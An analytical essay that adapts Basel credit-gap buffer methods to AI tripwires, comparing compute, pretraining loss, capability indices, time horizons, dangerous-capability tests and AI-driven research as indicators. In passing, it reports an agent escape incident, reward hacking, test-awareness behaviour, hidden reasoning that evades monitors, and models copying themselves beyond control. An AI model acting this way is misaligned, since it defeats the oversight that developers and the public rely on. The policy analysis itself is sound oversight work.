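The Basel Committee's guide turns credit and GDP figures into a suggested buffer in three steps. The first is to divide all the debt of households and non-financial businesses by GDP. This includes debt owed to banks, bond investors and foreign lenders, because banks can suffer from a boom that others financed, and a narrower measure would encourage lenders to move loans to wherever the regulator wasn't counting. The guide leaves out government debt because it tends to fall in good times and rise in bad ones, which would make booms in private credit harder to see.

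The second step is to subtract the trend. The guide uses the Hodrick-Prescott filter, a standard method of drawing a smooth line through a series. If y is the credit-to-GDP ratio and τ the trend, the filter chooses the trend that minimises

Σ(yₜ − τₜ)² + λ Σ[(τₜ₊₁ − τₜ) − (τₜ − τₜ₋₁)]²

The first sum penalises a trend that departs from the data, and the second penalises one that bends. The smoothing constant λ sets the balance between them. Economists normally use 1,600 for quarterly data on the business cycle. The Committee chose 400,000, which amounts to assuming that credit cycles last about four times as long as business cycles, because λ grows with the fourth power of cycle length (1,600 × 4⁴ is about 410,000). The filter is also one-sided, meaning that each quarter's trend uses only data up to that quarter, as a regulator would have had to do at the time.

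The third step converts the gap into a buffer. Below a gap of 2 points the suggested buffer is zero, and above 10 points it is 2.5% of risk-weighted assets. In between it rises in a straight line:

buffer = (gap − 2) / (10 − 2) × 2.5%

A gap of 6 points gives a buffer of 4/8 × 2.5% = 1.25%. For a bank with $400 billion of risk-weighted assets, that is $5 billion of extra capital.

In Britain, the gap passed 2 points in the third quarter of 2004, three years before the 2007 crisis began. In early 2006 credit stood at 134.3% of GDP and the trend at 128.1%, so the gap was 6.2 points and the suggested buffer about 1.3%. The gap reached 10 points that autumn. It kept growing through the crisis, reaching 23.8 points in early 2009, so it would not have helped regulators decide when to release the buffer. Drehmann and colleagues found no good replacement for that purpose. Of the economic and banking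 indicators, the best at marking the start of a crisis was a drop in credit growth below 8%, which caught only 43% of crises.

The Committee required the lower threshold to be low enough for the gap to cross it two or three years before a crisis, but high enough that banks would need no buffer in normal times. The upper threshold had to be low enough for the buffer to be full before a major crisis. The gap averaged more than 10 points in the year before 15 of the 24 crises that the Committee examined, between 2 and 10 points before four, and less than 2 points before five.

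Three of those five misses were Germany and Switzerland in 2007 and Japan in 2008, where much of the trouble came from abroad. Germany's credit-to-GDP ratio was about 11 points below trend, because its banks had lost money on loans to Americans, not in a boom at home. The researchers later got better warnings for German and Swiss banks by weighting each country's gap by how much the banks had lent there. The buffer's reciprocity rule has a similar effect.

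Even a correct signal could fade before the crisis began. Japan's gap averaged about 12 points in the third and fourth years before its 1992 crisis but only 2.5 in the final year, when the formula's recommended buffer would have been almost zero. The Committee also chose the thresholds to fit past crises, so their success with those crises is weak evidence that they will work for the next one.

### Disputes over the trend

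Rochelle Edge and Ralf Meisenzahl, economists at the US Federal Reserve, argued in 2011 that nobody can measure the gap reliably in real time. They recalculated past US gaps with later data and found revisions as large as the gap itself. Most of the revision came from the trend and little from corrections to the credit and GDP figures, because a few more years of data can change the trend estimated for earlier years.

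Drehmann and colleagues called this conclusion misleading, since regulators never have future data and the gap only needs to give warning without it. They recalculated the gap with a trend that also used data from later years. The recalculated gap had a noise-to-signal ratio of 17%, slightly worse than the 16% for the version that used only past and current data, although hindsight helped in a smaller sample. Their reply is a good defence of the gap as a warning but a weaker defence of the buffer formula. The formula adds about 0.3 percentage points of buffer for every point of gap, so a revision of 4 points would change the suggested buffer by 1.25% of risk-weighted assets, half of the maximum.

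Rafael Repullo and Jesús Saurina objected in 2011 that the gap tends to be high when GDP growth is low, so a regulator who followed it mechanically would raise requirements in recessions and lower them in expansions. They preferred to use GDP growth. Drehmann and colleagues answered that a recession is not the same as a credit crunch, since credit grew faster than prices in more than half of the 156 recessions in their data. GDP growth also gave false alarms in 54% of quiet quarters.

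Drehmann and Tsatsaronis (2014), in *The Credit-to-GDP gap and Countercyclical Capital Buffers*, conceded that many of the criticisms were accurate but said that critics misunderstood the gap's role as a common starting point for decisions. That answer depends on officials being willing to overrule the gap when it is misleading.

The longest argument has been about the filter. In 2018 the econometrician James Hamilton advised economists never to use it, because it can create patterns that aren't in the data and is unreliable for the latest values in a series, which are the ones regulators need. He proposed measuring how far a series has moved from a forecast based on its own earlier values. Central Banking's *BIS economists test fixes for credit-to-GDP gap* reports that Mathias Drehmann and James Yetman accepted these drawbacks but found problems with the proposed remedies too. In their 2018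 comparison across 41 economies, no alternative gave better warning of crises than the Basel gap.

The smoothing constant is also in doubt. In the BIS tests, a constant of 1,600 nearly doubled the noise-to-signal ratio, to 30%. But Kauko and Tölö (2019), in *On the long-run calibration of the credit-to-GDP gap*, used almost 150 years of data from 15 countries and found that the best value was much lower than 400,000. A very smooth trend also relies heavily on the distant past. SEACEN, a research centre for Asian central banks, says in *Credit where credit is due* that a lasting change in a country's financial system can distort the trend for about 20 years. This is a particular problem in countries whose banking systems are still developing. Adam Geršl and Jakub Seidler found that in several Central and Eastern European countries the gap wrongly showed excessive credit.

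The smoothing filter used to calculate the gap may add less than it seems to. Lof and Jylhä (2019), in *Mind the Basel Gap*, showed that the gap is nearly equivalent to the change in the credit-to-GDP ratio over the previous 16 quarters. A regulator could explain that change to the public in one sentence, and nobody would have to argue about a smoothing constant. The critics mostly accept that credit growing much faster than the economy is a warning sign, but they dispute where normal growth ends.

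In a BIS review, Aldasoro (2018) reports that credit, debt service and property prices each give useful warnings and work better in combination. Drehmann and colleagues had used only single indicators because a combined rule is harder to make simple and transparent. The Committee's guide remains in place despite these disputes, and the current BIS guidelines add a version of the buffer for booms in a single sector, such as mortgages.

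### What carries over to AI

Much of the BIS procedure would suit an AI tripwire. The researchers decided what the buffer was for before they compared indicators, and they said in advance what would count as a warning. They tested each indicator using only the information that a regulator would have had at the time. They also published the results for the indicators that performed worse, so critics could check the choice and propose something better.

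*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, July 2026) goes further and adapts the banking rules themselves to frontier models that companies use internally. Two parts of the proposal resemble the capital rules. One is "safety buffers", the testing, audits and restrictions that a risky model requires. The other is an index of how fast the whole industry is advancing.

Three scores determine a model's safety buffer. Effective Compute-at-Risk estimates how much damage the model could do if it went wrong. It multiplies the model's effective training compute by two factors between 0 and 1, one for its autonomy and one for how many systems and users it can reach. Cumulative Red-Team Hours counts the time experts have spent trying to make the model misbehave, giving less weight to hours from testers who depend on the company or have limited access. The Alignment Robustness Score, from 0 to 1, measures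 how consistently the model behaves safely under attack and in unfamiliar conditions.

In Mehta's worked example, a company has trained a research agent with 3 × 10²⁶ operations. Multiplying that by the agent's autonomy (0.70) and reach (0.15) gives a Compute-at-Risk of about 3.2 × 10²⁵. But the company has disclosed only part of what the agent can do, so the regulator uses the upper end of each estimate, 0.85 and 0.25. This raises the result to 6.4 × 10²⁵, above the strictest tier's threshold of 5 × 10²⁵. Testers have logged 1,680 hours, which count as only 588 of the 1,000 required, and the robustness score is 0.62 against a minimum of 0.75. The company must then restrict the agent's network access, stop it from writing to the system that builds the company's software, give it no new users or tools, and admit independent evaluators. Mehta presents all these thresholds as illustrations,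 to be replaced through a pilot.

The Capability Surge Index is meant to serve the same purpose as the credit-to-GDP gap. It tracks the growth rate of the leading companies' total Compute-at-Risk, results on dangerous-capability evaluations, and the rate of progress on standard tests of AI agents. When the index rises, a government coordinator would have to say publicly whether it will tighten the buffers, but could decide either way. Mehta gives no equivalent of the Basel thresholds of 2 and 10 points.

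The index could miss the surge it is supposed to detect, because Mehta scores autonomy and reach relative to the most autonomous and most widely deployed models so far. If every company's models became twice as autonomous in a year, the leader would still score 1 and the others' scores would not change either. The total would rise only if compute did, and the coordinator would have to notice the change from the evaluations and agent tests.

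A more basic difficulty is that AI capability has no known safe trend, whereas a credit boom is dangerous because credit has moved away from a level the economy can sustain. If some measure of AI capability doubled every six months for three years, it would grow 64-fold without departing from its trend, and an index of surges would show none. An index like Mehta's could help set the speed of AI development, but a pause needs a threshold for the capability itself.

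### Where the comparison with banking fails

Mehta lists several ways in which AI differs from banking, including that AI has no balance sheet to audit. Every loan is an asset for the lender and a debt for the borrower, so statisticians can check one set of records against the other, but they can't do that for a model's autonomy. Compute comes closest, because auditors can count chips and inspect records of their use. Also, no single bank can move a national credit total very far, whereas each of the handful of frontier AI companies accounts for a large part of any industry total.

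Another difference is that no market continuously prices the risk an AI company creates. This probably matters less for early warning than Mehta suggests. Markets do price the risk banks create, but in the BIS tests those prices were among the worst indicators that a crisis was building.

The difference in speed is more serious. British officials had twelve quarterly readings between the gap crossing the lower threshold and the start of the crisis, so they could have watched for a year and still had time to act. Mehta expects AI to surge over weeks or quarters and would shorten the measuring period to match. Mehta would also let a single dangerous test result tighten controls at once. But a shorter period contains fewer new models, so one unusual release could look like a surge. Establishing what is normal is also hard. Drehmann and colleagues required at least five years of data before using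 any trend and would have preferred ten, which is longer than most measures of frontier AI have existed.

AI also has no lender of last resort. In a banking panic, a central bank can lend freely to keep banks open. Mehta argues that nothing similar could help once a misaligned system has spread. That is probably true of a model that has copied itself beyond its developer's control, though a company can still withdraw a model it hosts. Without a rescuer, missing a real danger would do more harm, which is a reason to set thresholds lower than a bank regulator would. Even with rescuers, the 2008 crisis cost the worst-hit rich countries more than 10% of a year's GDP by 2010.

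The biggest difference is that nobody has a sample of AI catastrophes to test indicators on. A designer can work out how often a proposed threshold would have been crossed so far, but not what share of catastrophes it would have caught, and so can't calculate a noise-to-signal ratio. The BIS researchers also pointed out that some of their false alarms were correct warnings that came more than three years early, and an AI indicator that has fired without a disaster might be early too.

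Small samples limit what the banking results can establish. The researchers had data on the market prices for only four crises, which they said was too few for a firm conclusion. On the 18 crises with a full set of economic and banking data, money supply growth did almost as well as the credit-to-GDP gap, with a ratio of 16% against 15%. Across all 40 crises with money supply data, its ratio worsened to 53%.

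Someone designing AI tripwires could test indicators on smaller incidents instead, such as the escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026. That would at least rule out indicators that showed nothing unusual before those incidents. But it assumes that the same kind of warning signs precede small incidents and catastrophes. In banking, that assumption would have failed for GDP growth, which is a good guide to ordinary recessions but a poor one to banking crises.

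## What an AI tripwire could measure

With no past AI catastrophes to test it on, an indicator for an AI tripwire has to earn its place by its properties.

A tripwire measure should change before the danger arrives, leaving time to act, and should give a more dangerous model a worse reading than a safer one. The company must be able to take the reading before it starts using a model internally and again during that use, because the model that escapes or speeds up research may be one that no customer has seen. Outsiders should be able to check the figure. It should also mean the same thing at every company, or the first company to reach the threshold will argue that its rivals are just as far along.

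No candidate has all of these properties, and the first two conflict. In general, the earlier a company can take a measurement, the less it learns about what the model will do.

### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. For most language models, it is about six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the network) for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training text. Training a model with 200 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³) = 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations. An auditor can also estimate training compute from the hardware. If 20,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, run at 40% of full speed for 90 days, they perform about 6.2 × 10²⁵ operations.

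A company knows how many operations a training run will take before it starts, which makes training compute a convenient measure for lawmakers. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set their thresholds at 10²⁶. Crossing these thresholds triggers safety duties but does not require a pause.

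Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that laws with training-compute thresholds are based on the assumption that developers make models more capable mainly by scaling up pretraining, just as companies were turning to other methods, such as letting a model reason for longer before it answers. By late 2026 the thresholds were missing much of the frontier. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. He added that public estimates had typically been too high, so outsiders without the company's records had been misreading the indicator too. According to a detailed account of the post by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*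 (2026), Kaplan thinks that a developer with no limit on its pace could stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10²⁶ operations in a single training run.

Fixed compute thresholds become outdated because algorithms and data keep improving. Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year. If so, a capability that once took 10²⁶ operations takes 10²⁶ / 6ᵗ operations t years later, or about 1.7 × 10²⁵ after one year and 2.8 × 10²⁴ after two. To stay equally strict, the 10²⁶ threshold that California adopted in September 2025 would have to fall to about 10²⁵ by December 2026 and 10²⁴ by the spring of 2028. Anthropic has advocated a threshold of 10²⁵ since June, according to 机器之心.

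Lawmakers could write the decline into the rule, but they would need to know the rate. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on the public data and public model designs of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data reduced the compute needed for a given performance by a factor of 12, and better designs by a factor of 3.7. Together they reduced it by a factor of about 44 over six years, or 1.9 a year. At that rate, performance that took 10²⁶ operations to reach would take 5.3 × 10²⁵ a year later. The experiments used at most 10¹⁹ operations, ten million times fewer than the legal threshold, and the gains may well be larger at full scale. But after three years, thresholds based on the two rates would differ by a factor of about 30.

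To find the right rate, a regulator needs some other measure of capability, and it might be better to attach the tripwire to that measure. Compute is more useful as something to limit than as a tripwire. Kaplan calls it perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and later training all use it. A cap on a company's total research compute therefore slows the company down, even if the size of its largest training run is a poor guide to what its models can do.

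### Pretraining loss

Frontier models go through two main stages of training. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text. In reinforcement learning (RL), it attempts tasks, and the training process strengthens whatever behaviour earned a reward. Pretraining loss measures how well the model predicts text it has not seen before, at the end of the first stage. For a text of N tokens, it is

loss = −(1/N) Σ ln p(tokenᵢ | all earlier tokens)

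where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A perfect predictor would have a loss of zero. A loss of 0.90 corresponds to a typical probability of 41% for the right token, and a loss of 0.70 to about 50%. Perplexity is another way of expressing the same measure.

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a model's loss as a yardstick for the whole industry. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argued that the intelligence of modern AI comes mostly from training a predictor on a very large amount of data. OpenAI published the losses of its own models back to GPT-3.5, even though doing so shows competitors where the company stands. According to 机器之心, Pachocki sees several advantages in the measure. It summarises a broad range of abilities in one number, doesn't hit a ceiling as ordinary benchmarks do, and may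 give warning of abilities that nobody has thought to test. Developers can also measure it before reinforcement learning begins.

Under the proposal quoted at length in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026), developers would agree on "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements. They would not cross the first limit until they could understand and monitor AI well enough to meet a concrete milestone. Pachocki's example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which look for misconduct in the reasoning that a model writes out as it works. This is an almost complete tripwire, with an indicator, a response and a release rule, but no threshold. Pachocki comes closest to giving one with an expectation that further transformative capabilities will appear at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70.

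OpenAI may be close to that range. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two straight lines to the published losses, excluding the loss for OpenAI's unreleased model. OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. The unreleased model had a loss of 0.732 in November. If OpenAI's loss kept falling from there at the faster rate, it would reach 0.70 in about two and a half months and 0.68 in about four.

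The steep fall in loss may not continue. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, points out that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that its president, Greg Brockman, described the model of about March 2026 as the combined result of two years of research. On this reading, the fall is mostly OpenAI catching up. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the curve is nearly flat for the almost three years from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, so OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from training done after pretraining. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is partly an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but OpenAI admits that it measured the losses on a small amount of text.

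Kaplan replied on 4 December by also publishing Anthropic's losses. He argued that loss is an excellent research tool but has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. The table gives some of the values that 机器之心 reports from the two companies. The last column shows Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's version of the ECI |
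|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Anthropic's unreleased model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

Kaplan mainly objects that loss doesn't measure anything a model learns through RL. GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss but differ by 22 points in capability. A limit at 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and let through o3, which scored 12 points higher. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, highlights the same comparison of GPT-4o and o3. That comparison seems to rule out a limit based on loss alone, but not the use of loss as an early warning.

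Another objection is that developers could make their loss look worse while giving up almost nothing, since customers don't pay for a low loss. The last objection is that a limit on pretraining could push companies into heavier RL on smaller models, which Kaplan thinks is more dangerous. Anthropic runs thousands of RL environments, and a mistake in how one of them gives rewards can teach a model to chase scores. In automated audits of four Claude models that went through later training together, the larger models misbehaved less, with the misalignment score falling from 3.19 for the smallest, Haiku 5.5, to 2.67 for the largest, Fable 5.2. This is weak evidence, as Kaplan admits. All four models come from one company, and Fable 5.2 showed the most awareness of being tested, which may be why it behaved better.

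OpenAI worries that stronger pretraining lets models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which leaves monitors with less to read. Kaplan accepts that this is happening but expects monitoring models to improve too. METR's February progress report (2026) describes experiments in which one model watched another for signs that it was secretly working on a second task. Detection depended on how strong the monitor was relative to the agent. Kaplan's answer therefore works only if companies are willing to pay for monitors that keep up with their best agents.

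The two companies' numbers also can't be compared. GPT-6.2 Astra's loss is more than three times Fable 5.2's, yet the two are only three points apart in capability. Davidmanheim explains that Anthropic splits text into many more tokens per word, which lowers the loss per token. Suppose two models predict a text equally well, with a total loss of 760. If one company splits the text into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,300, they will report losses per token of 0.76 and 0.58. Dividing by characters instead of tokens would remove this difference, but every company would still have to use the same text, and it would have to be one that none had trained on. Mowshowitz thinks it is good enough for now if outsiders can follow each company's own trend.

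Even if losses were perfectly comparable, we still wouldn't know where to set the threshold. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI risk for decades, remarked that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. Pachocki also says that the capabilities at losses of 0.68 to 0.70 are unknown, and that developers may not be testing for them yet.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

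A benchmark stops being informative once every leading model gets nearly everything right. The ECI avoids this by joining many benchmarks of different difficulty into one scale. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on Anthropic's use of the index, explains that it relies on item response theory, which can estimate a model's score from whichever benchmarks it has taken. The basic equation is

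expected score of model m on benchmark b = 1 / (1 + exp[−a_b (C_m − D_b)])

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. A computer finds the values that best fit all the known results together, and the index then puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

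In late 2025, Epoch AI, the research group that runs the index, ranked Gemini 3 Pro first with a score of 154. Since April 2024, around when companies introduced reasoning models and expanded reinforcement learning, the best score had risen almost twice as fast as in the previous two years. The index captures those gains, which don't show up in pretraining loss.

Anthropic's version has reached much higher scores, but on a different scale. *Epoch AI*, another page of the same notes, says that Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, and that these overlap too little with Epoch's to compare the scores directly. The comparison between Claude and OpenAI's models is not quite fair either, because Anthropic tests Claude in its best internal configuration and OpenAI's models in their public one. A tripwire would need one organisation to run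 the same version for every company.

An AI tripwire would also need to cover unreleased models. By September 2026, Anthropic had an internal model that scored 181.8, higher than Fable 5.2, which was still its strongest released model in early December. Its November internal model scored another 4.5 points higher. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) puts the recent trend for Anthropic's models at 29 points a year. At that rate, the 6.9-point gap between Fable 5.2 and the best internal model is about 12 weeks of progress, so a tripwire that covered only released models would fire at least that late.

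The index cannot detect abilities that its benchmarks don't test. Epoch AI found that the recent acceleration shows up mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, which makes these skills easy to train with RL. Other skills may not have sped up. This is a serious limitation for a tripwire on persuasion or biological weapons, but a minor one if the danger is AI that builds better AI, since much of that work is programming and mathematics. Equal gains on the index can also have unequal effects. The ten points that take a model from useful assistant to independent researcher may change far more than the ten before them.

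### The time horizon

To find a model's time horizon, METR times human experts on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and has the model attempt the same ones. It then fits a curve in which the chance of success falls as tasks get longer:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the time an expert needs, and β sets how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The horizon h is the task length at which the model has a 50% chance of success. Unlike a loss or an ECI score, it is measured in units of time, which anyone, including a legislator, can understand. A rule could, for example, require an outside review before a company internally uses any model that can do a month of an engineer's work.

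The measured time horizon depends heavily on the chosen success rate. In early 2026 METR estimated a 50% horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, but the longest 80% horizon of any model at about that time was only about 70 minutes.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's November update on public models, that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. One cause is that few of METR's tasks are hard enough to show where a model's limit lies. This was already true of Opus 4.6, which succeeded at more than 80% of the tasks, and the upper end of METR's estimate of its limit was 60 hours.

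Adding harder tasks is expensive. Timing two experts on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks takes 3,200 hours of skilled work and could easily cost more than $1 million. By early 2026 horizons were growing about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. At the faster rate, a model with a 12-hour horizon reaches 32 hours in about five months, and building and timing the new tasks could take much of that time. Bank regulators have never had to extend the credit-to-GDP gap in this way, because it has no maximum value.

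A tripwire can still use a test that has reached its ceiling if the threshold is below the ceiling. A tripwire set at eight hours of work would have fired correctly in early 2026. But if a designer wants a threshold of a month of work and has no tasks that long, a high score shows only that the test can no longer rule out the danger. The designer should specify in the rule, in advance, whether such a score counts as reaching the threshold.

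### Dangerous-capability evaluations

The most direct approach is to test for the danger itself. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a test in which novices carry out a harmless simulation of the main steps of a biological attack, some with a model's help and some without. The indicator is the difference between the two groups' success rates. If 10% succeed alone and 30% succeed with the model, the model has added 20 percentage points.

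Such a test tracks the danger more closely than any general score, and its result is easy to connect to a response. But a trial with human participants can take months, and a company will not want to delay using its new model for that long. Automated tests are faster, but models reach the maximum score on them sooner. Opus 4.6 got the highest possible scores on Anthropic's tests for automated research. To decide whether the model had reached the next level of risk, Anthropic asked 16 of its researchers whether it could fully replace an entry-level remote colleague, and they said no.

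Surveys of this kind are a weak substitute. Reviewing Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) judged that a staff survey on model use provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. The sample was small, and the questions were coarse and had framing problems. METR's earlier research had also shown that well-calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get. The respondents also work for the company that would have to slow down.

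A dangerous-capability evaluation gives little advance warning, because a positive result means that the model already has the ability. That is acceptable if the company responds by restricting access to the model while it adds safeguards, as in Karnofsky's if-then commitments. But it makes these evaluations a poor basis for slowing a whole industry in time. They also miss dangers that nobody has thought of, which is part of Pachocki's argument for measuring loss.

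### AI's contribution to AI research

If the danger is recursive self-improvement, a designer can try to measure it directly, either by how fast models improve or by how much of the work of improving them is done by AI.

The best outside attempt to measure the speed of AI progress is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Using internal data, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research.

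Others accept that progress sped up but dispute the reason. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, that OpenAI's scores also started to rise about twice as fast in 2024. OpenAI introduced reasoning models that year, and coding agents were too weak to explain the change. Anthropic's scores did not speed up until late 2025, so its speedup could be the same gain from reasoning training, a year later. dprkay redrew METR's graph and found that the data also fit a sudden jump with the first Mythos model, followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one.

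The cause of faster progress matters a great deal for a tripwire on recursive self-improvement, though hardly at all for a rule that limits the pace of progress. The benefit of a new training method eventually runs out, whereas progress can keep accelerating if better AI builds better AI. METR had more evidence than these critics, but the public can't weigh it because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and say where redactions affected them, but it also reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. The outside check worked in that someone independent saw the data, but a rival company or a foreign government would still have to trust METR's account.

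Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, so a tripwire designer should want to know how much the figure changes when human experts or another company's models do the rating.

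Even an accurate share would not show how much faster the research goes. Thomas Kwa of METR has examined this problem using Anthropic's reports of rising code output. Suppose researchers spend half their time coding and half on other work, such as deciding what to try, and a project needs both in fixed proportion. If AI made coding instant, the researchers could spend all their time on the other half, and research would go at most twice as fast. If code output rises far more than that, either much of the extra code adds little or the proportion isn't fixed. The assumptions and conclusion are Kwa's own, and others at METR disagree with them. The example still shows why lines of code would make a bad tripwire.

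Anthropic's post proposes two companion measures: how well people oversee the actions of AI agents and how the company divides its compute. Lorica argues that AI's share of development work and the quality of monitoring deserve at least as much attention as the usual scores. Measuring oversight is especially useful to a tripwire designer because the risk depends on how well people catch bad actions as well as on how much of the work AI does. A company whose AI leads 50% of the research while people catch nearly every bad action may be safer than one whose AI leads 25% while people review almost nothing.

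All these readings come from a model already in use inside the company, so they can't prevent its first use. They also depend on records that only the company has. Even Anthropic didn't rely on current readings alone when it declared in November that it had met its own threshold for AI-accelerated research. It made that decision partly because of what it expected from future models.

### Using several indicators together

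| Indicator | Moves before the danger | Tracks the danger | Available before and during internal use | Outsiders can check it | Comparable across companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute of a training run | Yes, known before training | Poorly, and less each year | Before | Yes, with records of chip use | Mostly |
| Pretraining loss | Yes, before RL begins | Partly; misses RL | Before | With access to the pretrained model | Not yet |
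| ECI | Partly | Well in programming and mathematics | Both, if the company tests unreleased models | With access to unreleased models | Only if one body runs it |
| Time horizon | Partly | Well for software tasks, up to the test's ceiling | Both, but long tasks are slow to build | With access to unreleased models | Yes, on the same tasks |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | Hardly | Closely, for known dangers | Both, though human trials take months | With access and expert staff | Only with the same tests |
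| AI's contribution to research | Partly | Closely for recursive self-improvement | During | Only with deep access | Poorly |

The indicators in the table miss different things, which is the main reason to combine them. Loss would have missed the rise from GPT-4o to o3, but the ECI showed it. The ECI would miss a model that is unusually good at helping novices with biology, which a dedicated test might detect.

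Kaplan's counter-proposal to OpenAI combines several indicators. Developers would keep loss as an early warning and add a measure of general capability after training, such as the ECI. They would also test whether a model can evade the company's own monitoring, and track how much AI speeds up research and how far humans remain involved. Evaluators embedded in the company would test unreleased models during a waiting period before internal use. Mowshowitz had complained a few days earlier that Anthropic had not named a concrete alternative to loss. Kaplan's proposal provides one, but it lacks the simplicity that made Pachocki's single number attractive.

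How the indicators are combined matters as much as which ones are chosen. Suppose each of three indicators misses a real danger 30% of the time and gives a false alarm 10% of the time, and their errors are independent. If any one of them can trigger the response, the chance of a miss falls to 0.3³, or about 3%, but the chance of a false alarm rises to 1 − 0.9³, or 27%. If the response requires all three, false alarms almost disappear, but the chance of a miss rises to 66%. A designer could let any single indicator trigger a mild response, such as a longer waiting period, and require two for a halt. For a danger that might be irreversible, such as a model that can evade its monitors, one clear reading should be enough for a halt.

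That example assumes more independence than the measures have. The ECI, the time horizon and METR's estimate of research speed all depend heavily on tasks whose answers a computer can check, so a model that is much better at those tasks than at messy real work would raise all three. A test of monitoring or a trial with human novices would add more information than a fourth benchmark score, even if it is slower and more expensive.

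## Setting the level when measurements are noisy

The BIS economists could check a threshold for the credit-to-GDP gap against dozens of past crises. Someone designing a tripwire for AI has to work out a threshold some other way and allow for error in every measurement.

One way to set the level is to start from a particular disaster and ask what a model would have to do to cause it. For a biological attack, analysts would identify the steps at which most amateurs fail today and set the threshold at the point where a model can get novices through them. Everyone can then examine the reason for the number. But analysts may disagree about which step is the real obstacle, and this method provides no threshold for disasters that nobody has imagined.

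Regulators of nuclear plants and aircraft often start instead from a probability of harm that society will tolerate. Suppose a government accepts a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of a catastrophic attack made with a model's help, and expects 50 people a year to try. Each attempt must then have at most a 1 in 500,000 chance of success. No practical trial could confirm a rate that low. If 300 novices attempted a harmless simulation and all of them failed, evaluators could conclude only that the success rate was probably below 1%, which is 5,000 times the limit.

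A designer can also work from the costs of the two errors. Suppose that safe models score 5 points below some danger level on a capability index, that dangerous ones score 5 points above it, and that measurement error has a standard deviation of 4 points. One model in ten is dangerous, and a miss costs 100 times as much as a false alarm. The threshold with the lowest expected cost, relative to the danger level, is then

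(4² / 10) × ln[(0.9 × 1) / (0.1 × 100)] ≈ −3.9 points

A threshold 3.9 points below the danger level would miss only 1.4% of dangerous models but would stop 39% of safe ones. People who expect a miss to mean extinction will want to weight misses much more heavily relative to false alarms, which lowers the threshold further. The formula can't settle how bad a miss would be, but both sides have to state their assumptions to use it.

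### What experts agreed on

*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) asked experts from government, industry, universities and civil society how far they agreed with 98 statements. Of the 379 people invited, 166 took part in September and October 2024. The table gives the average answer to some of the statements, on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

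| Statement | Average |
|---|---|
| Outsiders should be able to verify thresholds | 1.56 |
| Conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set | 1.54 |
| Companies should pause if a model crosses a red line, a capability unacceptable whatever the safeguards | 1.27 |
| Capability thresholds should follow from threat models | 1.05 |
| Companies should pause if a model exceeds a capability threshold and they can't add adequate safeguards | 0.83 |
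| Thresholds should be numbers or ranges of numbers | 0.62 |
| Risk thresholds should follow from cost-benefit analysis | 0.59 |
| Capability thresholds should determine whether to pause development | 0.50 |
| A model that exceeds a risk threshold should face a strict rule, such as a ban on release | 0.00 |
| AI companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |

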